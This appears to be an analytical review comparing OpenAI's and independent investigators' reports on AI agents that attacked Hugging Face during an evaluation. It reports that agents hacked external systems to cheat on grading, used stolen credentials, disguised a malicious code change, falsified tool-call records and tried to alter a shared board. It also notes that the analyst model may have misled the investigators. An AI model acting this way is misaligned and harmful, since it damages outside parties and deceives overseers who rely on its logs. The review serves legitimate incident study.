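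To estimate how much was still missing from their transcripts, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that wrote each one. They found the agent and the action for 93 messages, the likely agent but not the action for 6, and neither for 1. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it. Some transcripts ended too early, and others had lost material when an agent's computing environment reset.

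If the agent is known for 99 of the 100 sampled messages, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all messages with a known agent is about 94.6% to nearly 100%. For the 93 messages with a known action, the corresponding interval is about 86% to 97%.

The investigators could only detect gaps this way if an agent had posted to the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would be missing from both the sample and the search for transcripts that mentioned the board, though the earlier search for signs of intrusion might have caught some of these agents. Agents also communicated through other parts of the server and outside services, but the investigators believe these channels carried only a small minority of the relevant messages.

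The board could also have lost messages, because agents had administrator access by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. The investigators found attempts to delete or edit messages, but none that succeeded. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but they did not have the transcripts from 19 July that might have shown whether this had happened.

These gaps have little bearing on whether agents broke into Hugging Face. They matter more for claims that something never happened, such as the claim that no agent warned a human. The investigators searched their transcripts for warnings and found three to six cases in which an agent considered giving one, but none in which it tried.

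### False entries and estimated times

Agents had falsified tool-call records in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. The investigators learned this only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed it. All the false entries they found were small, obvious tests. The search that found them missed some known cases, so the true share is probably higher. A more sophisticated falsification might leave no sign in the transcript.

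The investigators found no reason to doubt the recorded tool calls in most of the transcripts. But if an important claim depends on a single entry, an investigator should check that entry against the records of the server that received the call.

OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with this finding. OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their records, but says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Perhaps the graders and monitors use different logs, or the two teams examined different attempts. On the transcripts, the independent finding deserves more weight because it includes a count and examples, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI's monitors received the same false entries.

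The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. They had only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said that it could not feasibly reconstruct the rest within the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had received the current time in a tool result, and spread the steps between two such moments evenly:

estimated time = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (steps since t₁ / steps between t₁ and t₂)

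Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160. Step 120 is a third of the way between them, so its estimated time is 14:10. If one command between steps 100 and 120 took 20 minutes, the estimate would be at least 10 minutes too early.

OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions so the investigators could test their method. The investigators had already found times for ten of these actions, and those times were accurate to within seconds. They had estimated the other ten, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. Although none of these ten estimates was badly wrong, the sample is small enough that up to about 26% of all estimates could be, at 95% confidence.

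The investigators also ran a much larger test, in which they hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. But most of these cases were easy, because known times tend to occur close together. The reconstructed times are therefore good evidence of how the attack developed from hour to hour, but they usually can't establish which of two agents acted first when their actions were a minute apart.

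### An AI model as the main reader

The investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarize the transcripts, because nobody could have read them all in six days. OpenAI gave them free access to the model, and they estimate that their usage was worth about $400,000. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on Sol, and the rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

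Sol made the investigation possible but also introduced mistakes. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The first analysis did not clearly explain that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

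Wijk and colleagues checked samples by hand, but they say they often had to defer to the model's analysis and can't rule out that it deliberately misled them. Counts that depend on a model's judgement, such as the 700 attackers, are therefore less certain than a count of entries on the board. A second reading by another company's model could have caught some mistakes.

### What the agents were looking for

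OpenAI and Hugging Face both report that the agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation, and they give similar accounts of what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Hugging Face wrote in its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, that the agent inferred that the company might host the benchmark's reference solutions. Fortune (2026) also reported in July that the models had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

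Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated grader worked. Many agents had an impossible task because the specified flaw could not be used to retrieve the flag. They had already worked out how to calculate the flags but believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

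The investigators had Sol examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
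| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Sol labeled about 60% of the agents as mainly seeking information about the grader, and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate. For example, an agent might have wanted a record of another attempt because it contained a solution or because it showed how the grader had judged that attempt.

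The independent explanation seems more convincing because it explains why agents kept searching after they had worked out the flags. But it relies on written reasoning, which is imperfect evidence of why a model acts. The disagreement might help OpenAI decide whether to protect its solutions or its grader more carefully.

### How independent the independent report was

OpenAI's report starts with incidents during training in May, continues through the company's response in late July, and concentrates on what the agents reached and which controls failed. The independent report covers 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all its evidence from 7 July onwards, and concentrates on how the agents behaved and worked together. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the independent one is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

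The accounts also differ on some smaller facts. OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and shared them with the other agents. Wijk and colleagues describe what appears to be the same discovery but mention two working credentials. The teams may have counted differently, and the original message could probably resolve the discrepancy.

Where the reports agree, they are only partly independent sources. OpenAI gave the outside investigators the transcripts, the copy of the message board and the explanations of how it had assembled them, and its own report drew on their investigation. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI says that the security company CrowdStrike and other external advisers helped to validate its understanding of the incident, but OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike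 to help with its response.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits of about two days each. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but could not run the internal model that drove most of the attack or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30. The investigators state that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers cannot check this, but the statement is more reassuring from the investigators than it would be from OpenAI.

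They accepted no payment apart from free use of the model. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. In their favour, they published a finding about false records that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, and their repeated requests for data made the report more complete.

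Both companies also revised their reports as they learned more. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues that such changes don't discredit the earlier reports if the organizations date and explain their corrections, so that readers can still find out what each knew at the time.
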